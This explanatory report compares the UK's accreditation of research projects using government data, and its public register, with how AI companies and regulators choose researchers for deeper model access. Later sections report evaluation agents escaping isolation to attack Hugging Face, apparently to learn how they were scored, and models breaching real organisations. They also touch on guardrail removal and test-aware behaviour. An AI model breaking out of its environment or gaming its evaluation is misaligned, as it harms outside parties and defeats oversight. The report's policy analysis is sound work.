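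The right to appeal covers only the Research Accreditation Panel's processes and procedures. A researcher whose draft never reaches the Panel, or whose data owner refuses, has no Panel decision to challenge. In the example of 100 drafts, the two applicants the Panel refused could appeal, but the 30 who dropped out earlier could not.

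## What the public register shows and leaves out

The UK Statistics Authority adds each project it accredits to a public register, so anyone can look up who is using which government data, and where. The register does not include the public-good statement or any other explanation of why a project passed, and it has no field for results.

### Six fields and three entries

The register is a spreadsheet on the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* page, with a list of projects that is correct as of 1 June 2026. It covers all projects under the Digital Economy Act and, since 9 September 2021, those under the Approved Researcher gateway in the 2007 Act. It has six fields:

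- project number and name
- accredited researchers
- legal gateway, meaning the Act that permits the access
- protected data accessed
- processing environment
- accreditation date.

An edition from April 2025, which the UK Statistics Authority published as a table on a web page, also names each researcher's organisation. Three of its entries show how much projects differ:

| Field | Zero-hours contracts | COVID-19 Infection Survey | Exploratory Analysis of Health Data Asset |
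|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 2020/037 | 2020/027 | 2021/141 |
| Researchers | One, at Queen's University Belfast | Well over 100, mostly at the ONS | Five, at the health department |
| Gateway | Digital Economy Act | Both Acts | Both Acts |
| Data | ONS surveys of work and wellbeing | Infection survey linked to vaccination, death and property data, among others | Births, deaths, census, job vacancies and infections, among others |
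| Environment | UK Data Archive | ONS Secure Research Service | ONS Secure Research Service |
| Date | 29 May 2020 | 28 April 2020 | 11 November 2021 |

The zero-hours entry leaves out the applicants' argument about councils and care firms. Outsiders can read that argument only because the Authority published the statement as an example for other applicants.

The COVID-19 entry is dated April 2020, but its gateway field mentions data added after 9 September 2021. The Authority evidently updates entries without recording the date of each change. An outsider cannot tell which researchers were on the project at the start or when they gained access to each dataset.

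The health entry gives the least detail about its project's purpose. Exploratory projects cannot publish their outputs, so the public can learn that five officials had access to de-identified data on births, deaths and infections, but not what they wanted to find out or what they found. The entry also lists the 2007 Act, probably because the research power does not cover health service records, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the entry does not show which legal gateway was used for each dataset.

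### What the entries add up to

The first 349 entries in the April 2025 edition cover projects accredited between October 2019 and March 2022:

| Field | Value | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Digital Economy Act only | 342 |
| | Both Acts | 5 |
| | 2007 Act only | 2 |
| Year | 2019, from October | 22 |
| | 2020 | 117 |
| | 2021 | 162 |
| | 2022, to March | 48 |
| Environment | ONS Secure Research Service | 265 |
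| | UK Data Archive or UK Data Service | 67 |
| | SAIL Databank, in Wales | 12 |
| | Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency | 4 |
| | Integrated Data Service | 1 |

The yearly figures are not totals for the scheme, because the entries are not in strict date order and later entries may include more projects from the same years. One reason the 2007 Act appears so rarely is that the register leaves out projects approved under it before September 2021. The entries show more clearly that most projects were hosted in two places, with the ONS and the UK Data Archive accounting for 95% of them (332 of 349).

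The data field shows that early projects mostly used ONS surveys of workers, households and businesses. Of the 349 entries, only five list criminal court records from the Ministry of Justice, and eight list a dataset that combines records from the Department for Education, the Department for Work and Pensions and HMRC. Few projects in these years therefore used records linked across departments, but this may have changed. According to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), its partnership with the ONS has brought more linked data from other departments into the Secure Research Service, which now offers 142 datasets.

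Anyone who repeats the count should check the entries by hand. Two numbers, 2020/030 and 2022/036, each belong to two different projects, and a few projects appear twice. The ONS service appears under two spellings, so a spreadsheet filter would treat it as two environments. Most dates put the month first, so a British reader could mistake 07/09/2020 (9 July) for 7 September.

### What an outsider can check

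A journalist who reads a study based on court records can look up in the register whether the researchers had an accredited project, which records it covered and where they worked. If the study uses a dataset missing from the entry, the journalist can ask why. A charity can find out which consultancies use data about the people it helps.

The register also supplements the Panel's minutes. For example, the Panel conditionally accredited the concessionary fares project in December 2019, but the register dates the project to 14 February 2020, presumably because the processor had met the condition by then.

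The register also doesn't show which projects needed major revisions, or whether the Panel or a processor's staff checked each one. The Office for National Statistics' *2022 SRS Year in Review* lists novel use of data as one reason to send an application to the Panel. A field showing who checked each project would therefore help outsiders find the projects that officials considered unusual.

The register also has no field for who commissioned or funded the research. For example, five people at the consultancy Simetrica had a project on how the Grosvenor Square Gardens scheme affected local wellbeing. The client could have been a public body or a property company. Either could have commissioned research for the public good, but readers would need to know which it was to judge the project's primary purpose.

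### The missing reasons

According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*, the accreditation decision is based on the evidence in the application form. The register contains almost none of that evidence. It omits which of the six public-good grounds the applicants relied on, who they expected to benefit and how reviewers assessed the risk of harm. Refused applications do not appear in the register, and summaries of them are hard to find elsewhere.

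The reasons may also have changed before the decision. The Office for National Statistics told researchers in 2022 that its staff might question an application's public good one or more times before sending it to the Authority. The register would not show that a vague proposal had become a useful one at this stage, only that it passed.

The Authority could easily fill part of this gap by adding the chosen ground and the 100-word summary from the application form to the register. This would require no new work from applicants.

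Publishing whole applications is harder to justify. A rival team could copy a research design, and a company or department that expected criticism could put pressure on the researchers before they had any results. The Authority could avoid most of these problems by publishing the summary immediately and the full public-good statement when the project ends. It would still need to remove some details, such as the names of people at organisations that had agreed to help.

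### medConfidential's criticism

medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of health data, called for much more openness in May 2020, in comments on a review of the data-sharing powers in Part 5 of the Act. Its most detailed complaints concerned the powers for public services, debt and fraud. It welcomed the government's register for these powers but wanted every entry to include the application and the minutes of the decision. Officials had published some of this paperwork and withheld the rest, and the group had been asking for it for well over a year. That register is separate from the Authority's. The Central Digital & Data Office's *Digital Economy Act register* covers agreements under those powers and civil registration, but not research projects.

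On research, medConfidential argued that departments were taking advantage of different transparency rules. It accused ADR UK of funding secret projects for departments in return for more data. It wanted substantive details and all outputs of every project to be public on the same terms as other publicly funded research. It also proposed that ADR UK pay no more than 49% of the direct costs of civil servants on short-term projects, so that departments could not use research money for work they would not fund themselves.

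The comments do not name a secret project, so a reader cannot use them to assess that accusation. The group also accepted that decisions made through ADR UK's approval process were not necessarily wrong, given the information available. But its request for project details does not depend on bad faith, because a register entry with a harmless title can come from a department with an honest project or from one with something to hide.

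The funding proposal has a clearer drawback. medConfidential wrote that the limit it proposed would block Data First, the Ministry of Justice's programme for linking its records, at least as ADR UK funded it at the time. The five projects on criminal courts in the early register all used Data First records. A strict limit might have prevented some wasteful projects, but it could also have delayed Data First and the research on ethnicity and the courts that used its records.

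Outsiders can now download the list of research projects, but the register still has no fields for proposals or outputs, and the Panel's recent minutes add little about them. The register therefore does not meet most of the demand for substantive details, though some researchers publish their plans elsewhere.

### The duty to publish results

Accreditation also requires research to be transparent, so the results must be openly available. ADR UK's *accessing data for research* says that peer review during publication further reduces the risk of harm. Unlike the people who accredit a project, peer reviewers can see what it found. But a consultancy or department may publish a report without sending it to a journal, so not every project gets this check.

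The 2026 draft criteria in *Digital Economy Act 2017* would require researchers to publish within a "reasonable timeframe" and in a way likely to be permanent. Researchers would also have to acknowledge the public authority that supplied the data, so that others can verify the work. In exceptional circumstances, the UK Statistics Authority could allow a different timeframe. It could also let researchers omit details that "would jeopardise the research's contributions to the public interest". The justification would have to appear on a public register.

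If researchers published warning signs of benefit fraud, fraudsters could learn to avoid them, and the findings would become less useful. The researchers could reasonably publish how much fraud they found and leave out the signs.

The exception fits other harms less well, such as the stigma that a map of benefit fraud by neighbourhood might cause. Read literally, it would not allow researchers to omit the map, because publishing it would not reduce what the research contributes. Yet under the draft's separate condition on ethics, they would be expected to minimise the harm, perhaps by publishing figures for larger areas. The Authority should make clear that researchers may also omit details to avoid this kind of harm.

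A department might also use the exception to avoid embarrassment. It could claim that hostile headlines would make staff less willing to act on the findings. Publishing the justification would discourage this only if the wording were specific. Outsiders could challenge a statement such as "We have left out five warning signs that would help fraudsters avoid checks", but they would have nothing specific to challenge in "full publication would not serve the public interest".

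The draft sets no limit on how long publication may be delayed, so a long delay could have the same effect as secrecy. It also does not specify which register would hold the justifications. It requires a register of researchers but says the Authority "may also choose" to publish an overview of projects. A duty to explain omissions would work better if the project register were also compulsory and included an expected publication date.

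### Whether the promised benefit followed

The register does not list the publications that researchers report to the Authority, or show whether a project is still running. According to ADR UK, the Secure Research Service has about 800 live projects at any given time. An outsider who finds no publication from one of them cannot tell whether the team is late, has given up or is still analysing the data.

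The ONS's case studies show that some projects have led to change, but not how often, because projects with no visible effect are unlikely to be chosen. Matching a case study to its register entry can also take some work. At least two entries from spring 2021 fit the description of the research on ethnicity and the courts, one on ethnic inequalities in the criminal justice system and the other on racial bias in court outcomes. If either was the source, about three years passed between accreditation and the ministry's response in 2024, so a check after one year would have missed the benefit.

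Unlike the case studies, the register lists projects that nobody selected for their success. An outsider could search for publications by each team, starting with the 139 entries from 2019 and 2020 in the table above. Those projects' first five years had ended by December 2025, although some may have extensions. The search would give a minimum publication rate, because some papers will have different titles or authors from the register entry and could be missed.

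Checking for benefits would be harder, because the outsider would not know what most of the teams had promised. Based on the published statement for the zero-hours project, the outsider could ask councils whether they used the findings when planning their budgets. But the register does not indicate whether to ask employers, trade unions or ministers about "Wellbeing in different occupations", accredited in October 2020.

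## How AI research projects are chosen for restricted access now

A researcher who wants restricted access to a commercial AI model has to ask the company that made it. The company decides whether the work is worthwhile, how much of the model to show and often what the researcher may publish. The UK Statistics Authority accredits research projects before they can use government data, but no public body does the same for access to commercial AI models. Public bodies do allocate research grants and computing time, and in the EU a regulator can require large online platforms to give researchers data.

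### Free credits for public models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, give selected researchers free credits for their application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send questions to a model and receive answers. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites work on responsible deployment, reducing the risks of AI, and AI's effects on society. OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and the credits work only with its public models. The grants directory Granted AI lists the maximum as $1,000 in credits.

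Anthropic has a narrower purpose test. According to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the credits are for safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) topics "that we consider high priority". A 2025 version of the guidance excluded nonpublic and experimental models.

A project can therefore pass either company's test and still get no deeper access than a paying customer has. This may be enough to measure how often a model gives wrong medical advice, but interpretability researchers need the model's internal activations. OpenAI also runs a safety fellowship with a stipend and computing support, and it prioritizes research ability over formal credentials when choosing fellows. OpenAI says that even these fellows get no access to its internal systems.

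Approval of a project's purpose does not necessarily cover its methods. Safety researchers often try to make a model misbehave, which can look like misuse. OpenAI's FAQ includes a question from a researcher who thinks the company banned their account because of their research. OpenAI replies that it supports responsible safety research but that its usage policies still apply. By contrast, the UK's Digital Economy Act protects an approved disclosure from most other legal restrictions.

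Anthropic's AI for Science programme has a purpose closer to public good. BusinessGhana's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research* lists three criteria: the applicants' contributions to science, the potential impact of the research, and how far AI could speed it up. It reports a maximum of $20,000 in credits over six months, but The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reports $20,000 a month. The Decoder also reports a biosecurity review, so the programme considers possible harm as well as benefit. But under the official rules, updated in August 2026, Anthropic chooses "in its sole discretion" and applicants agree to accept its decisions, so a refused applicant could hardly argue that the company had misapplied its criteria.

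### The argument for deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known case for giving outside auditors more than black-box access, which was all that most of them had at the time. The paper calls for two more kinds of access.

One was "white-box" access to the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. With gradients, an auditor can search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour instead of guessing. An auditor who can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) can check whether its refusals conceal a dangerous ability. The other was "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. This could show, for example, that a developer had never tested for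 a particular danger.

To address the risk of leaks, Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could analyse model weights through a special interface without receiving a copy, or work on the developer's premises under legal duties. UK researchers already use government data in much the same way.

Since then, the argument has extended to when auditors get access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to testing only the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

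- A model can cause serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in the test a poor guide.

One recent exercise supports the second reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent one employee to test OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Querying a public model would probably not have exposed them.

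Deeper access does not by itself make test results reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from tests beyond the specific settings used. An evaluator with training records can examine more settings, but still has to judge whether they resemble the ones that will matter.

### Anthropic's three tiers

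In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let "embedded" evaluators work inside their companies. Both also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic has since given METR what it calls employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Without access to the architecture, they could be unable to do some interpretability work.

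Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions and evaluators may challenge these in public. In the top tier, evaluators get access similar to an employee's, with publication rights similar to those in the middle tier. METR is in the top tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and may get more access after that.

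Anthropic's selection criteria concern the evaluator more than the project. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company asks for expertise in assessing advanced models and for independence, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is a difficult case for the independence criterion. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may be large enough not to depend on this income, but it has a reason to keep its business partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

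METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its work. A company could therefore put pressure on METR by threatening to withdraw access. There is some evidence that METR has resisted such pressure or not faced it. In May 2026, before it had employee-like access, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which concluded that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion.

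### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI started with tighter restrictions. When METR (2026) evaluated the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

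| Assessor | What it will study | One limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI must pre-approve the employees it can talk to freely |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
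| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI provides internal resources such as source code, training data and model versions saved at different stages of training, "based on what each evaluation needs". This resembles the UK rule that a project may request only the data it requires. In the UK, however, the reviewers who apply that rule did not produce the data, except when the data are the ONS's own.

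Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the clearest account of how its pilot will work. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

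Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people working for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. The blogger thezvi quotes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers.

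Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She also values employee interviews because they reveal what an outsider has missed. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. As thezvi notes, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

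OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It may do so, and Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027. But the pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise, because Transluce says its current access is not comparable to an employee's.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating research projects and audits as the same thing. A research project with a specific question can work well with limited access, and the UK scheme deliberately stops researchers from following up anything else they notice in the records. An auditor needs to be able to follow up, because the most serious problem may be something the company has not thought of or would prefer to hide. A fixed scope is therefore more acceptable for Transluce's review of particular tests than as support for a general claim that OpenAI's models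 are safe.

### Public grants and computing time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds outside research through themed calls. Its Systemic Safety Grants, which opened in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 per project for work on protecting society from AI risks. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with a fund of £15 million. Applicants to either had to fit the theme and convince reviewers that the research was good. A grant does not oblige any developer to give researchers access to its models, so successful applicants may still have to negotiate for it.

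Public schemes also choose AI research projects to receive computing time. The UK's AI Research Resource provides it on national supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. In the United States, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource in January 2024. Its first call favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the foundation announced the first 35 projects that May. Reviewers in such schemes have to rank proposals because computing time is limited. The UK public-good test involves no ranking, because one economist's use of court records does not stop another from using them.

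The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research service based at Northeastern University, offers something closer to weight access. It runs large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher sends in code that reads or changes a model's activations while the model runs, and gets the results back without downloading the model or owning the hardware. Anyone can get the same weights elsewhere, so the service has little reason to refuse a project as dangerous, and its main constraint is computing capacity. A developer could use a similar system for private weights, but would then need to decide whose code to run.

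### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The closest legal counterpart to the UK test is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which took effect in stages from 2022. It lets a public authority require very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to share data they would prefer to keep secret. It does not create a general right to inspect AI model weights.

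Researchers apply to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, and the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. The research must help detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what the platform does to reduce them. Under the Act, these risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. A study that used a video platform's viewing records to find out whether it recommends dieting videos to teenagers with eating disorders would fit. A study that used the same records to find out which songs become popular probably would not, although under the UK criteria it might count as understanding a social trend.

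The researchers must also belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must protect the data, request no more of it than they need and publish their results free of charge.

If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would create significant risks to security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must suggest another way to meet the request. Unlike a UK government department, a platform cannot refuse because it expects the study to be embarrassing.

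In July 2025, the European Commission set out the detailed procedure in a delegated act, a set of rules made under the main law, which has applied since 29 October 2025. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and must publish an overview of each request it makes to a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. That decision concerned publicly accessible data, which has a separate, simpler route under Article 40, so it shows that the Commission will enforce access but not how regulators judge a project's purpose.

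### Compared with the UK test

| Scheme | Who decides on the purpose | Accepted purposes | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK research power | The Authority | Any of the six public-good grounds | Accredited projects, without reasons |
| Developers' credits | The company | Topics the company supports | Criteria in general terms |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, in negotiation | Assessing the company's models and safeguards | Main terms, then reports with redactions |
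| Public grants and computing | A public funder | The theme of each call | Funded projects |
| Article 40 | A national regulator | Systemic risks and measures against them | An overview of each request to a platform |

The UK accepts the widest range of purposes, including a simple check of an official figure. The AI schemes mostly require a connection to safety or to another subject that the company or funder has chosen. A narrower range of purposes is easier to defend for model weights, which could do more harm if misused than de-identified records could. But "high priority" topics are a poor basis for choosing projects if the company sets the priorities, because a researcher who thinks the company is focused on the wrong risks may not qualify.

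An AI company makes both of the decisions that the UK divides between the Authority and the data owner. If the company rejects an interpretability project, outsiders cannot tell whether it found the research unconvincing, feared a leak or wanted to avoid criticism. Under Article 40, the regulator judges the purpose, and the company can raise only practical objections. The regulator's independence matters more here than the evaluators', because even a fully independent evaluator can study only what the company agrees to show.

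The UK scheme does less well at publishing reasons for its decisions, both approvals and refusals. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it does, readers will learn more about refusals in this one six-week pilot than they can learn about UK refusals from the minutes of 18 Research Accreditation Panel meetings.

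## Rewriting the public-good test for model weights

A test for access to model weights could keep much of the UK test. The largest change would be to add a separate question about harm, because a developer cannot make weights safe to share with researchers in the way that a processor can make records safe by de-identifying them.

Some conditions need hardly any change. A project should still be lawful, name everyone who will have access and publish its results, with an exception for dangerous details similar to the exception in the UK's 2026 draft. The primary-purpose rule also carries over. If a start-up wanted a developer's weights mainly to train a cheaper copy of the model, its project would fail this rule even if it also offered to publish a useful paper on the model's mistakes.

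### Counterparts to the six grounds

Each public-good ground has a plausible counterpart for AI research:

| UK ground | Counterpart for model weights | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for public policy | Evidence for laws, standards and other public decisions about AI | Would a safety test that a law requires miss some dangerous models? |
| Evidence for public services | Evidence on the use of AI in public services | Does a model that summarises medical notes leave out allergies? |
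| Evidence for decisions with a significant economic or social benefit | Evidence for decisions likely to make AI significantly safer or more useful | Which of two training methods leads to less false medical advice? |
| Checking existing research | Checking research on AI models, including developers' own claims | Does a model resist misuse as well as its developer reports? |
| Understanding social or economic trends | Understanding how models work and behave | How does a model represent the difference between true and false statements? |
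| Improving existing research | Improving tests of models and the reporting of results | Do models behave differently when they recognise a test? |

The ground on checking existing research carries over most directly. An outsider often cannot check a developer's claim about a model's internals without access to them. As in the UK, a result that confirms the claim would count as much as one that refutes it. Developers often replace their models, so a team that gets access months after a claim is made may test a different model. Developers would have to keep the version behind each published claim long enough for others to check it.

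The ground on social and economic trends needs the most rewriting, because it doesn't cover research into how a model works, such as how it does arithmetic. Without new wording, many interpretability researchers would have to claim a policy use that their work may not have. There is a case for accepting research that aims only at understanding, since researchers often cannot tell in advance which discoveries will matter. But understanding a model better can also help someone make it more capable, and curiosity may not justify the risk of the weights leaking. Reviewers could accept such research as a public good if it would significantly extend understanding, and then limit its access. Much of this research could start on an open-weight model.

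### Benefits outside the UK

The UK application form requires a clear benefit to the UK, which is a poor criterion for access to model weights. The requirement is reasonable for records that UK public bodies collected from the people they serve, but people all over the world use AI models, and a flaw can affect users anywhere. If a team in Nairobi wanted to find out whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, a UK-only test would exclude the project or push the team to invent a British beneficiary.

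The adapted test should therefore count benefits to people in any country. A government that pays for access and wants to put its own taxpayers first could do so when it allocates the money.

A national limit makes more sense for where people access the weights. The UK's draft criteria in *Digital Economy Act 2017* would require processors to block access from abroad and take reasonable steps to detect people who disguise their location. A similar rule for weights would make it easier to prosecute someone who stole them, without restricting who could benefit from the research.

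### Whether a project needs the weights

A UK project may not request more data than it requires. For model weights, reviewers would mostly be comparing types of access:

- an open-weight model
- queries to the closed model
- supervised access to the closed model's weights or activations in a secure environment
- a copy of the closed model's weights.

Reviewers should consider an open-weight model first, because a project cannot leak weights that are already public. Such a model will often be enough for research on models in general, such as developing a method of detecting false answers from a model's activations, but not for checking a developer's claim about its newest model. Researchers can check some of those claims, such as how often the model refuses medical questions, by querying it, but they need supervised access to check a claim about its activations. An applicant who wants a copy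 of the weights should have to explain why the same analysis could not run in the secure environment.

How often an open-weight model will be good enough depends partly on how far such models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the average lag at four months, using an index that combines many standard tests for comparing models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This standard is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up even if its score is slightly lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months.

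The true lag may be longer than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

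The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, lagged by four to seven months, depending on the type of cyber task. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged the same model significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

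Reviewers could use these figures to ask whether the research would still be useful if the team waited four to eight months for an open-weight model of similar ability. Most research on how models work in general probably would be. Waiting would make less sense when testing a new model that millions of people will use in the meantime. An open-weight model with the same score is also a different model and may have different flaws, so waiting would not let a team check a specific claim about a closed model.

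The lag also affects how long approval should last. UK accreditation can last five years, but a team that needs a closed model today may be able to do the same work on an open-weight one next year. Approval should therefore be for a named version of the model and last for months, with an extension if the team still needs that version.

### Why developers cannot de-identify weights

De-identification works for school and court records because researchers rarely need the names. Dangerous knowledge can't be deleted from a model the way names can be deleted from a record. A model's knowledge of biology is spread across its weights, and some of what could help a user develop a vaccine could also help them make a disease more dangerous. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that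 an open-weight model's guardrails can be removed. Anyone with a copy of a closed model's weights could try to remove its guardrails too.

Developers can also try to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, a technique called unlearning, but this changes the model that researchers are studying. A team cannot find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack by studying a version without that ability, and a team studying something else cannot be sure that unlearning left the relevant part of the model unchanged.

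More capable models also tend to have more dangerous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and found correlations of between 81% and 88% between general ability and knowledge of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical. Developers may still find ways to make capable models without this knowledge, but they cannot expect a highly capable model to lack it by default.

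A reduced version of a model would suit some projects. A team studying political bias could work on a version without knowledge of hazardous biology, then ask the developer to repeat the main test on the original. Reviewers should ask whether a reduced version would be enough, much as UK reviewers might ask whether a project could use year of birth instead of the exact date.

For other projects, protection has to come from the secure environment and from checks on what leaves it. Staff in the UK check that results do not identify anyone. With model weights, they would also have to recognise results that could help someone reconstruct the model or remove its guardrails.

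### Projects that can help and harm

A dual-use project is one whose methods or results could be used for harm as well as good. Suppose a team develops a way to remove a model's refusals so that it can check whether they conceal dangerous abilities. The project would meet the ground on checking developers' claims. If it succeeded, the team would have better evidence about the model, but also a method that criminals could use on other models.

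In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Browser makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner, but attackers can also learn from the result. A test based only on benefits would approve such a study without any assessment of which group was likely to act first. No access test could have prevented this study, because the model was already public.

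People disagree about whether attackers or defenders usually act first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different findings, because a weakness that a software company can fix overnight is safer to reveal than one that every hospital must fix itself. Applicants should therefore explain who would need to act on a dangerous finding and how long that would take.

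The UK criteria deal with harm under ethics, while Research Data Scotland defines public good as a "net good", which takes harm into account. For model weights, a separate question about harm would work better. If reviewers gave only one overall judgement, an applicant could offset a small chance of very serious harm with ambitious claims about benefits, and outsiders could not see how reviewers had assessed either. Reviewers would still have to weigh harm against benefit, because almost any useful test of a dangerous ability carries some risk. They should first establish what risk remains after precautions, and then decide whether the expected benefit justifies it.

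A harm question could also give developers an excuse to block criticism. A company might argue that an embarrassing finding would damage trust in AI and so harm the public. The question should therefore cover harm to people, property and security, and exclude damage to the developer's reputation.

### When the model itself can act

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a cybersecurity evaluation. According to METR's investigation that August, about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

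A cybersecurity evaluation could easily pass a public-good test, because policymakers and developers need to know what models can do. Yet such an evaluation harmed Hugging Face, which was not running it. The harm came from how the developer ran the evaluation, so even a perfect judgement of its purpose would not have prevented it.

Under the UK scheme, a secure environment only has to control what people do with data such as court records, because the records cannot do anything by themselves. An environment for testing AI agents also has to control what the agents do. Before approving such a test, reviewers should ask whether the agents could reach the internet or any real system, what would happen if the isolation failed, and whether the test needs as many agents as proposed.

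The people running the environment would need the power to stop a test immediately, without waiting for a panel. The UK's draft criteria would let the Authority suspend a project, for example after a data breach, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days, so a suspension might come too late.

Many projects would need only a short answer to these questions. For example, a model with no tools or network connection has little opportunity to affect anything else while a team records its activations as it processes a fixed set of sentences.

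### Why the word "safety" is not enough

Researchers can describe work that mainly makes models more capable as AI safety research, so reviewers who approved every project with that label would save time but could approve such work too.

Ren and colleagues investigated this problem in safety benchmarks. They gave each of the 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results that best captures the differences between models. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model:

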